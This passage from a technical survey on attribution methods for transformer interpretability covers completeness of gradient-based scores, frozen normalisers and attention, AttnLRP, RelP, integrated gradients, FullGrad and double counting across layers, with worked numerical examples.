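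so the scores are 48/125 and −48/125, and they sum to zero. Euler's theorem predicts this, because doubling the vector doesn't change its direction. If the researcher freezes the length at 5, the metric becomes the first coordinate divided by 5. The scores are then 0.6 and 0, which sum to the true output.

The zero is a correct answer to the question of what happens if the whole vector shrinks slightly. It just has nothing to do with the size of the metric. In a model such as GPT-2, which normalises the stream before every block and again before the output, one can work out what the plain scores of a layer do sum to. Scaling the stream at some depth doesn't change the size of what the next block adds. It changes only the balance between the existing contents of the stream and the later additions, and the final normaliser removes the overall size. Apart from a tiny constant in the normalisers,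 the layer's total is therefore

$$\sum_t x_{l,t} \cdot \nabla M = -\sum_{\text{later blocks } b}\; \sum_t b_t \cdot \nabla M ,$$

where $b_t$ is the output of block $b$ at position $t$. Suppose the stream holds (3, 0) and the last block adds (0, 4). The block scores −0.384 and the stream before it scores +0.384, while the metric is 0.6. After the last block there is nothing left to add, and the total is zero.

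Multiplication causes the opposite error. Let the metric be $ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so each factor scores 6 and the sum is 12, twice the metric's value of 6. Each score is right on its own, since setting either factor to zero removes 6, but setting both to zero also removes only 6. Products like this are common in transformers. Attention multiplies weights by values, and the gated MLPs in many newer models multiply two numbers to compute each neuron's activation.

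In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in general that if two functions each have complete scores (counting those of the biases), the scores of their product sum to twice the output, and those of their quotient sum to zero.

### The two conservation equations

Ali and colleagues work out how much each part of a transformer adds to the total or removes from it. An attention head turns token vectors $x_i$ into outputs $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, where the weights $p_{ij}$ are the softmax of the match $q_{ij}$ between a query vector $x'_j$ and the token $x_i$. (They leave out the value matrix, because it amounts to a separate linear step afterwards.) Let $S_x$, $S_{x'}$ and $S_y$ be the summed plain scores of the tokens, the queries and the outputs, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the metric at $y_j$. Then

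$$S_x + S_{x'} = S_y + 2\sum_j g_j \cdot \operatorname{Cov}_j(q, x).$$

The covariance measures whether the tokens with the best match also have distinctive vectors, weighting each token by the attention it receives. They derive this form by assuming that the attention-weighted averages of $q$ and $x$ are zero. This assumption is unnecessary, because each of the two error terms in their general formula equals the covariance anyway. The proof does require the match to be linear in the query and in the token, with no bias terms.

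In a small example, a head attends to two tokens, represented by the single numbers 4 and 0. The query is 1, and each token's match is 0.275 times the query times the token. This gives matches of 1.1 and 0, attention weights of 75% and 25%, and an output of 3. The covariance is 0.82, so the plain scores sum to 3 + 2 × 0.82, or about 4.65. The excess over the output is largest for heads that pick out one distinctive token, which are often the most interesting.

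The second equation concerns LayerNorm, a normaliser that subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the plain scores of its outputs sum to $S_{\text{out}}$, those of its inputs sum to

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + v}\, S_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the vector's entries, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The equation leaves out the learned scaling and shift that usually follow. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, the sum of the scores below the LayerNorm is about a millionth of the sum above it. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative ones can cancel, as in the (3, 4) example.

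### Freezing attention weights and normalisers

The remedy is to treat the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. Both components then behave as linear maps, for which $k = 1$. The researcher changes one line of code for each component and runs gradient times input as before. On a set of movie reviews, this reduced the time per explanation from 0.017 to 0.012 seconds because the backward pass required less computation.

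Ali and colleagues first checked the sums on two transformers, one trained on movie reviews and the other on handwritten digits. With freezing, the sum of the input scores closely followed the output, with small differences probably due to biases. Without freezing, the sums on the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They then tested whether the scores ranked the inputs well on nine datasets of text, digits and molecules. For text, they started from a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of their score, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On the movie reviews, the area under the resulting curve was 0.847 for the plain scores, 0.855 with frozen attention, 0.907 with frozen normalisers and 0.908 with both. Freezing both gave the best result on all nine datasets. Freezing the normalisers produced most of the gain and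 helped on every dataset, while freezing attention alone helped on six. These tests evaluate rankings of input tokens, so they provide only indirect evidence about heads and neurons inside the model.

Scores that add up more accurately don't always rank the parts of an input much better. Mehri and colleagues froze attention weights, normalisers and the gates of activation functions in image transformers, and halved the gradients of products. On a test that deletes the highest-scoring parts of an image first, the average result for gradient times input across four datasets improved only from 37.0 to 38.1. On one of those datasets, a set of X-rays, it fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

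When attention is frozen, the queries and keys receive no gradient, so the scores leave out all influence through where the model attends. An earlier head that affects the metric only by changing where later heads attend gets a score of exactly zero, and a researcher who ranks heads by these scores will discard it. Freezing a normaliser leaves out a smaller effect of the same kind. In the (3, 4) example, setting the second coordinate to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1, because the vector gets shorter. The plain score of −0.384 accounts for most of this change, but the frozen score is zero.

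### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to freezing attention for this reason. Their method belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that start from the output and redistribute it backwards, one layer at a time, aiming to preserve the total at each step. Ali and colleagues' frozen version is also a form of LRP. AttnLRP uses a separate rule for each kind of operation:

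- For a product, each factor gets an equal share of the output's score. This equals the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, with zero as the reference.
- For the softmax, the rule is $\mathcal{R}(x_i) = x_i\left(\mathcal{R}(s_i) - s_i \sum_j \mathcal{R}(s_j)\right)$, where $\mathcal{R}$ stands for a score, $x_i$ is an input and $s_i$ an output. This rule isn't complete. A softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ everywhere, so they treat part of the score as belonging to a hidden bias.
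- For a normaliser, the score passes through unchanged, which is equivalent to freezing the divisor.
- For an activation function with one input and one output, the input gets the whole score of the output.

The last rule matters because earlier implementations neglected this step, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). At an input of 1, GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08. The plain gradient-times-activation score at the input is therefore 1.08, which is larger than the output.

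In the example with the tokens 4 and 0, the output is 3 and the second token scores zero under all the methods.

| | First token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output if set to zero | 3 | 1 | – |
| Plain scores | 3.82 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| Frozen attention | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0.21 | 1.91 |

Freezing scores the token exactly right but misses the query's effect. AttnLRP attributes only part of the query's effect to the query and assigns the missing 1.09 to the hidden bias. The plain scores have the least accurate sum, but they are the only ones close to both individual effects.

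Achtibat and colleagues removed input tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the highest and once starting with the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves. For Llama 2 7B predicting Wikipedia text, the area was 0.18 for plain scores, 7.85 with attention and normalisers frozen, and 10.93 for AttnLRP. When Mixtral 8x7B answered questions about a passage, the highest-scoring token in the passage was part of the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with freezing. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap to Mixtral's extra gates and softmax layers. For Flan-T5-XL, which has fewer of these, the figures were 94% with AttnLRP and 91% with freezing.

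*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion on BERT, an older text classifier. The researchers removed one token at a time, measured the change in the output, and correlated these changes with the scores. On short movie reviews the correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews it was 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the benefit of freezing came from the middle and later layers. But when they removed tokens cumulatively from the short reviews, AttnLRP scored slightly better, 0.83 against 0.79. Even ranking tokens by the measured effect of removing each one scored only 0.78 on that test. The two tests evidently measure different things, so they can't show which method is better in general.

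You et al. also show that the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them 6 each and the last one 12. Multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of scores are complete, so completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the result by the full 24.

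### RelP

AttnLRP scores measure against zero, whereas attribution patching uses a second prompt. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine the two approaches. They keep the formula for attribution patching and replace the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP computes for the node:

$$\text{score} = (a' - a) \cdot \rho .$$

The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Its rules freeze the divisor of each normaliser and the gate inside each activation function. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLPs, the rules also halve the gradient of each product. The paper lists frozen attention as a possible rule, but the experiments didn't use it, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

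RelP was tested on 100 prompt pairs from the John and Mary task by correlating its scores with activation patching results. Each cell gives the correlation for ordinary attribution patching first, then the one for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
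| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin for MLP outputs, and it needed no extra passes. The results are weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, though it isn't clear whether its size is the cause. All the numbers come from one simple task.

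The normaliser example suggests why freezing helps here. If patching turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), which has the same length, the output rises by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. The frozen estimate of this change, (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, is correct, while the ordinary gradient gives 0.64. Two similar prompts probably produce vectors of similar length, so this may be the typical case. If patching turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), the output stays at 0.6. The ordinary gradient correctly gives no change, while the frozen estimate is off by 0.6. So RelP's scores don't have to sum to the difference between the two prompts. Its rules are designed for completeness relative to zero, and the frozen values all come from the original prompt.

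### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients restore completeness without freezing anything. Instead of taking the gradient at one point, the researcher moves the activations gradually from the reference $h'$ to their actual values $h$ and adds up the gradients along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, define the score for any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that runs from $\gamma(0) = h'$ to $\gamma(1) = h$:

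$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

The standard choice, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a straight line, which gives

$$\text{IG}_i = (h_i - h'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(h' + \alpha(h - h'))}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha .$$

This is the usual product of a gradient and a difference in activation, with the gradient averaged over the line. The proof of completeness takes one line, because the chain rule turns the sum of the integrands into the derivative of the metric along the path:

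$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} M(\gamma(\alpha))\, d\alpha = M(h) - M(h').$$

The proof works for every smooth path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses paths that follow known causal relations between the inputs. Different paths can divide the same total differently, so the choice of path is an assumption that can change the scores.

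Hesse and colleagues prove that if a metric is homogeneous of degree $k \geq 1$ and the reference is zero, the straight-line integral equals the plain score divided by $k$. In the product 2 × 3, for example, each factor has a plain score of 6 and $k$ is 2, so the integral gives each factor 3. This shortcut doesn't work for most networks, and Hesse and colleagues report that computing the integral usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

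Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the sum as a sanity check. It can show that the steps are too coarse, which easily happens with a normaliser and a reference of zero. In the (3, 4) example, with an $\epsilon$ of one millionth added under the square root, almost all of the rise from 0 to 0.6 happens within the first thousandth of the path from zero. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the scores sum to nearly zero instead of 0.6. A second prompt is a safer reference in this respect, because the line between two ordinary vectors rarely passes close to zero.

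Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend the method to hidden units. They move the network's input $x$ along a straight line from a reference $x'$, and define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$ as the part of the integral that flows through it:

$$\text{Cond}^{y} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

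The conductances of a single hidden layer sum to the change in the output if no connection skips the layer. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed directly on the hidden layer, along the path that its activations trace as the input changes. That path is usually curved. Moving the hidden activations in a straight line instead gives the same total, but each unit's share may differ.

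Completeness doesn't guarantee better predictions for single units. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off image filters one at a time in the Inception network and compared the drop in the output with each filter's score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation, which isn't complete. They argue that removing one filter at a time artificially favours the gradient. They also trained classifiers on the five filters each method ranked highest, and the average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to 88% against 84%.

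In newer results for language models, how well gradient times input works depends heavily on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks attention heads and MLPs by several methods and scores the resulting circuits, where higher is better. On four tests of subject-verb agreement, gradient times input scored between 1.10 and 1.26, about the same as integrated gradients and AttnLRP. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20 and AttnLRP 0.72 to 1.19.

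### A free check on each layer's total

With a second prompt as the reference, the correct total for a layer is known in advance. Suppose the researcher uses activation patching on the whole residual stream at depth $l$, at every position. The later layers receive nothing except the residual stream, so they now compute exactly what they computed on the second prompt. The metric must take its value from that prompt, whichever depth the researcher chose. To first order, then,

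$$\sum_t \nabla_{x_{l,t}} M \cdot (x'_{l,t} - x_{l,t}) \approx M(\text{second prompt}) - M(\text{original prompt}) \quad \text{for every } l.$$

Attribution patching already computes everything in this formula, so the check needs no extra passes through the model. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 when the names are swapped. The scores of the residual stream should sum to −6 at every layer. If they sum to −5.5 at layer 20 and −1.5 at layer 2, the linear estimate is fairly good for layer 20 as a whole but misses three quarters of the effect at layer 2. A researcher could then use integrated gradients for the early layers only.

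The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, and the metric must compare the same two answers on both. The sum must include every position, even those where the tokens are identical, because earlier differences can change the stream there too. With a reference of zero, the check requires an extra model run for each depth to find the model's output when the stream there is set to zero.

The check also works for RelP and other methods that modify the gradient. For integrated gradients it tests only whether there were enough steps, because the total is otherwise correct by construction. If the total is wrong, some scores in the layer must be wrong, but errors that offset each other can leave the total correct. Multiplying all the scores by a constant to correct the total wouldn't change their ranking within the layer.

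## Why scores from different layers overlap

If the residual-stream scores at one depth account for the whole change in the metric, adding the scores from two depths gives twice that change. Scores of heads and MLPs in different layers also overlap, though less obviously.

Take a small linear network. The embedding (the first vector the model assigns to a token) contributes 1 to the output. Layer 1 writes a constant 2. Layer 2 reads what layer 1 wrote and writes 1.5 times as much, which is 3. The output is the sum of all three, 6. With zero as the reference, the scores are:

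| | Total effect | Direct effect | Residual stream at this depth, later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum | 9 | 6 | 10 |

Layer 1's output of 2 reaches the final sum directly, with a slope of 1, and through layer 2, with a slope of 1.5. The gradient is therefore 2.5, and layer 1's total effect is 2.5 × 2 = 5. This score includes the 3 that layer 2 writes, which is also layer 2's own score, so the total is 9 instead of 6.

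Each total-effect score correctly predicts the effect of zeroing one layer alone. Zeroing layer 1 lowers the output by 5, and zeroing layer 2 lowers it by 3. Zeroing both lowers it by 5, not 8, because layer 2's output is already 0 when layer 1's output is 0. The sum of 8 correctly predicts the effect of subtracting 2 from layer 1's output and 3 from whatever layer 2 then computes. In that case layer 2 computes 0, which the subtraction changes to −3, so the output falls from 6 to −2.

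The residual-stream scores in the last column are running totals, so adding them counts the embedding three times, layer 1 twice and layer 2 once. The increases from one depth to the next are 1, 2 and 3, which are the direct effects. Without freezing, the stream's scores are 1, 6 and 6, because the score after layer 1 also includes the stream's effect through layer 2.

### Counting paths

A path starts at a source, which is a value the network doesn't compute from other nodes, such as the embedding or a constant. It passes through one or more nodes and ends at the output. Its value is the source's value multiplied by the slopes along the path. The example has a path from the embedding with value 1, a path from layer 1 directly to the output with value 2, and a path from layer 1 through layer 2 with value 3.

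In a linear network, a node's total-effect score is the sum of the values of all paths through it. The sum over all nodes therefore counts each path once for every node on it:

$$\sum_n S_n = \sum_p k_p v_p ,$$

where $S_n$ is the score of node $n$, $v_p$ is the value of path $p$, and $k_p$ is the number of nodes on the path. In the example this gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 9.

The overlap grows with depth. Suppose a model has 48 blocks, and each adds a tenth of the current residual stream back to the stream. The total-effect scores of the embedding and the blocks then sum to about 5.4 times the output. Every block has the same total-effect score, although the last block's direct effect is 88 times the first block's. Ranking layers by total effect can therefore give very different results from ranking them by direct effect, even in a linear network.

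A sum equals the output if it counts every path exactly once. One way is to choose a set of nodes that every path crosses exactly once. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of whether language models can notice changes to their own activations, calls such a set a complete cut. All influence must pass through the set, and no member can lie downstream of another. The embedding and layer 1 form a complete cut, and their total-effect scores sum to 1 + 5 = 6. The embedding and layer 2 don't, because the path straight from layer 1 to the output avoids both, and their scores sum to only 4.

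Direct effects count each path at its last node, so they can be added over all layers. The total effects of the original sources can also be added, because each path has one source. In the example, the embedding's 1 and the constant's 5 again add up to 6. The two sums divide the output differently. Layer 1 gets 2 of the 6 when direct effects are used to show which components wrote the answer, and 5 when the sources' total effects are used to show where the answer came from.

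In a real transformer, these sums are only approximate unless the researcher restores completeness, as described in the previous section. But the overlap doesn't depend on linearity, because by the chain rule an earlier node's gradient is always computed from the gradients of later nodes. When the reference is a second prompt, constants are the same in both runs and cancel, leaving only the token embeddings that differ between the prompts as sources.

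### FullGrad adds up sources

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the sum over sources to explain image classifiers. For a ReLU network with inputs $x$ and biases $b$, they prove that

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b .$$

The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1. This turns the network into one without biases, for which gradient times input is complete. In the example, the input term is 1 and the bias term is 2.5 × 2 = 5.

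They also prove that scores for the inputs alone cannot both determine the output and stay constant when the input moves within a region where the function stays the same. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and a constant, and $D$ scores that depend only on these parameters cannot capture all of them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that FullGrad's total includes the biases' contributions, so it differs from how much the output changes when the input is set to zero. In the example, zeroing the embedding lowers the output by only 1, whereas FullGrad explains the full output of 6.

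For activation functions other than the ReLU, Srinivas and Fleuret add an "implicit bias", which is the function's output minus its slope times its input. For GELU at an input of 1, it is 0.84 − 1.08 = −0.24. Adding this term makes the sum exact for any network, but not necessarily informative. In the normaliser example from the previous section, the plain scores of (3, 4) sum to zero, so the implicit bias would equal the whole output of 0.6.

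The heat maps that Srinivas and Fleuret publish do not preserve the exact sum. Before adding the maps for the inputs and biases, they take absolute values, rescale each map to between 0 and 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that the practical version leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. The rescaled maps did best in tests that remove pixels from photographs, but maps that kept their signs worked much better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

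### FullGrad+ and AttCAT add up layers

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, apply attribution methods to image transformers starting from every layer in turn, then add the resulting maps. Combined with FullGrad, this gives FullGrad+, which Mehri and colleagues also use in *LibraGrad*:

$$\text{FullGrad+} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} x_l \cdot \nabla_{x_l} f \;+\; \sum_b b \cdot \nabla_b f ,$$

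where $x_l$ is everything that enters layer $l$. (The actual method keeps the score of each image patch separate, and the formula gives their total.) Running FullGrad from every layer would count the biases of later layers repeatedly, so FullGrad+ includes each bias only once. It still adds the activations at every depth. In the example, the embedding scores 1, the stream entering layer 2 scores 6 and the constant scores 5. The total is 12, twice the output.

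The version with repeated biases is easier to correct. If FullGrad is exact for the network, running it from each of $L$ layers gives $L$ complete explanations that sum to $L$ times the output, so dividing by $L$ makes the result complete. Without the repeated biases, the total is $Lf - \sum_l l B_l$, where $B_l$ is the contribution of the biases in layer $l$, and no fixed divisor makes this total complete.

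*AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a method for text classifiers, has the same overlap. It multiplies each token's vector by its gradient at every layer, weights the result by attention, and adds the layers. The paper describes a token's information at one layer as its information at the previous layer plus its interactions with other tokens. By that description, the sum includes the same information again at every layer. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) subtracts a reference activation first but also combines all layers.

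For the sentence "i do not like this movie", the word "not" has a final AttCAT score of 0.72, which includes 0.19 from the first layer and 0.14 from the second. This doesn't mean that "not" accounts for 72% of the prediction. Qiang and colleagues use this sentence to argue for adding scores across layers instead of using rollout, an earlier technique that multiplies layers together and leaves every token in the sentence with a score near zero. The example shows that rollout can reduce scores to near zero, but not that the sum across layers is meaningful.

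Even so, these sums often rank tokens and image patches well. Qiang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from texts and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. AttCAT caused the largest fall on five of six datasets, including 0.53 against 0.42 for the best competitor on IMDB film reviews. The deletion test in *LibraGrad* gives a similar picture for images (higher is better):

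| Method | Ordinary gradients | With *LibraGrad*'s corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, first layer only | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 36.6 | – |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| AttCAT | 49.4 | 61.8 |

FullGrad+ does much better than integrated gradients, even though only integrated gradients are complete. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so counting every contribution twelve times would not change the result. Adding scores across layers may also average out noise. *SkipPLUS* reports that explanations starting from the first layers were often noisy, and that leaving out the first half of the layers improved several methods.

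The overlap can still distort the ranking of tokens, because it doesn't multiply every token's score by the same factor. Suppose tokens A and B each contribute 3 to the output of a 12-layer model that reads its answer from the last position. Layer 2 moves A's contribution to the last position, and layer 10 moves B's. If the researcher adds the scores of the vectors entering each layer, A gets 2 × 3 = 6 and B gets 10 × 3 = 30. The last position gets the remaining 36 of the total 72. B scores five times as high as A only because its contribution stayed at its original position for more layers.

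Something similar probably affects AttCAT. Its scores for "i do not like this movie" fade to nearly zero in the last layers. Qiang and colleagues attribute this to the tokens' vectors becoming more alike. Another likely reason is that BERT's classifier reads only a special token at the start of the text, so the gradient at every other position is zero at the last layer's output.

### An exact sum over layers

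In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) examines at which layers the probability of a predicted token arises. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normaliser and output matrix to the residual-stream vector at one position, skipping the remaining layers. Nguyen then computes integrated gradients of the target token's probability along a line from the vector at one chosen layer to the vector at the next.

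The integral along each line equals the difference between its endpoints, so a layer's score is

$$\text{score}_j = p(h_j) - p(h_{j-1}),$$

where $p(h_j)$ is the probability read from the vector at the $j$-th chosen layer. In a sum over layers, everything cancels except the final probability minus the probability at the starting point, which is the average vector over the sequence. The default version takes these differences directly and needs no gradients. Applied to the example, with the output itself in place of a probability, the readouts of 1, 3 and 6 give layer scores of 1, 2 and 3.

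Nguyen tries the method on Llama-3.2-1B answering "What is the capital of Vietnam?". The model writes "Hanoi" as two tokens. For the second token, "anoi", layers 12 to 16 score 0.025, 0.015, 0.180, 0.190 and 0.59, so the probability becomes readable mainly at the end. For the word "capital", layer 12 scores 0.959. But layer 12 is the first layer Nguyen chose, so its score covers everything from the starting point up to that layer. Adding an earlier layer would split the 0.959 between the two.

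Nguyen acknowledges that, to get an exact sum, the readout ignores everything that later attention and MLP blocks do with a vector. If a layer prepares information for later use, at this position or another, its score does not include that use, just as layer 1 in the example scores 2 instead of 5. Nguyen writes that a method cannot have both total effects and an exact sum. This is true for the outputs of successive layers, but the total effects of sources do add up exactly in a linear network. Nguyen proposes to check whether removing the layers with high scores lowers the probability most, but has not yet run the experiment.

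### Reading a heat map of layers and positions

Researchers often show scores as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. If the nodes are residual-stream vectors and the reference is a second prompt, every row should sum to about the same total. One row may be brighter than another just because it contains larger positive and negative scores that cancel, or because the linear estimate is worse there, so brightness doesn't show that a layer is more important. It is more useful to compare positions within a row, which shows where the effect is at that depth. If the effect fades at one position and appears at another a few rows later, attention has probably moved it.

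For MLP or attention outputs, the row totals can differ, and each one estimates the effect of patching that layer's blocks at every position. If layer 20 has a larger total than layer 30, patching it should have more effect, but adding the two totals doesn't give their joint share.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides a good case. The study adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, usually at layer 37 of 62, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. To trace the effect, the study scores each sparse feature by

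$$\text{NI} = \frac{1}{\Delta M} \int_0^{s} \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}\, \frac{\partial A}{\partial s'}\, ds' ,$$

where $A$ is the feature's activation, $s$ is the strength of the injection and $\Delta M$ is the total change in the metric. Over a complete cut, the scores sum to 1, provided they include the part of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct. The study says explicitly to sum over one cut, such as a single layer, and not over all layers.

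In the 1-2-3 example, let the constant 2 be the injected vector. Its total effect is 5. The stream after layer 1 carries all of this effect. Layer 2's output carries 3/5, or 60%, and the other 40% bypasses layer 2. Adding layer 1's 100% to layer 2's 60% would be meaningless because the 100% already includes the 60%.

The study's MLP heat map shows a strong positive score at layer 45 for most concepts and a positive score at layer 38 for several. These scores very likely overlap. In other experiments, the study finds that features in the layers just after the injection suppress features at layer 45 that normally make the model answer "No". Part of layer 38's score therefore probably reflects an effect that reaches the output through layer 45.

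Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This was the largest drop for any layer, which supports the peak there. The peaks in the attention map, at layers 39 and 61, were a poor guide to the effect of removing a layer, since removing whole attention layers barely changed detection. Possible explanations in the study are that attention is redundant here or that detection depends mostly on MLPs.

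The study also maps gradient attribution by layer and token, averaged over 19,200 trials with injections at layers 30, 40 and 50. The tokens that mark the start of a speaker's turn stand out in the middle and late layers. Comparing tokens within a layer is straightforward, but comparing layer 35 with layer 55 is harder because layer 55 comes after the injection in every trial, while layer 35 comes after it only in trials with an injection at layer 30.

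### Normalising each layer separately

Scores often differ so much between layers that some rows of a heat map look blank. A common fix is to divide each layer's scores by the largest one in that layer. Scores of 8, 1 and 1 in one layer and 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 in another then look identical. This keeps the order of the positions within each layer, but readers can no longer use the colours to compare layers. In the 1-2-3 example, where each layer has only one node, total effects of 1, 5 and 3 would all become 1.

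Rescaling each layer to run from 0 to 1 is riskier still, because it also subtracts the smallest score. A layer whose scores all lie between 0.0100 and 0.0101 would fill the full colour range, even if the differences were only noise. Dividing by the layer's signed total gives proper shares for the residual stream, but it hides any error in that total and produces huge numbers if the total is close to zero.

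Normalising layers before adding them also changes how much each layer counts. LayerCAM, a method for convolutional image networks, normalises each layer so that all layers contribute more equally, because the maps of earlier layers tend to have smaller values. Mehri and colleagues reject this for image transformers, where they want the noisy early layers to count for less. Both choices are meant to rank pixels well, and neither makes the total a measure of effect. For a heat map, it is safer to keep one scale for all layers, or at least to print each layer's original total next to its row.

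### Steering one feature at several layers

The same double counting can occur when a researcher alters the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the problem for cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues warn that strengthening a feature by adding its contribution at every layer it writes to can double its effect, and that the excess can compound over many layers.

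In the 1-2-3 example, suppose a single feature represents both layer 1's output of 2 and the 3 that follows in layer 2. To double the feature's strength, a researcher adds 2 at layer 1 and 3 at layer 2. But layer 2 responds to the extra 2 by adding another 3, so the output rises by 8 instead of 5. Adding one steering vector to the residual stream at several layers has a similar effect, because the stream still carries the earlier additions when the next one is made.

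Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs once at the start, then hold every MLP up to a chosen layer at these values. After that layer, the model runs normally. In the example, they would fix layer 1's output at 4 and layer 2's at 6, and the output would rise by 5, as it should.

The drawback is that holding the MLPs fixed overwrites any knock-on effects within the range. Holding every layer fixed would reveal nothing about how the model responds, so no single range captures a feature's entire effect. For example, Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer model with a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group". Features for "Analytics" work mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before the range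 reached layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range freezes the later features that pass the effect on. Their alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range and so includes the knock-on effects, but errors can build up as it repeatedly converts activations into features and back.

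## Combining scores along paths between layers

A component's total-effect score shows how much the component matters, but not which later components pass its effect on. To find that out, researchers score the edges between components and combine these scores along paths.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended attribution patching from components to edges. The score of the edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$ is

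$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M ,$$

where $a_u$ is the sender's output on the original prompt, $a'_u$ is its output on the second prompt, and $x_v$ is the receiver's input. The score estimates what would happen if only $v$ received the sender's output from the second prompt, while all other components still received the original. The change reaches the receiver directly, but from there it can take any route to the metric.

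The method needs no more passes than ordinary attribution patching. A receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the metric has the same slope with respect to each of them, and one gradient per input is enough. A head has three inputs, one each for its queries, keys and values. Counting these separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the same three passes score them all. (This covers only edges within a position. Haklay and colleagues' method adds the edges between positions.)

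The metric can't be a measure of how far the patched output is from the original, such as the KL divergence. Syed and colleagues point out that this distance is at its minimum on the original run, so every gradient is zero there.

The 1-2-3 network from the previous section has four edges. With zero as the reference, and with positive scores for edges that raise the output, they are:

| Edge | Sender's output | Gradient at receiver's input | Score |
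|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 → output | 2 | 1 | 2 |
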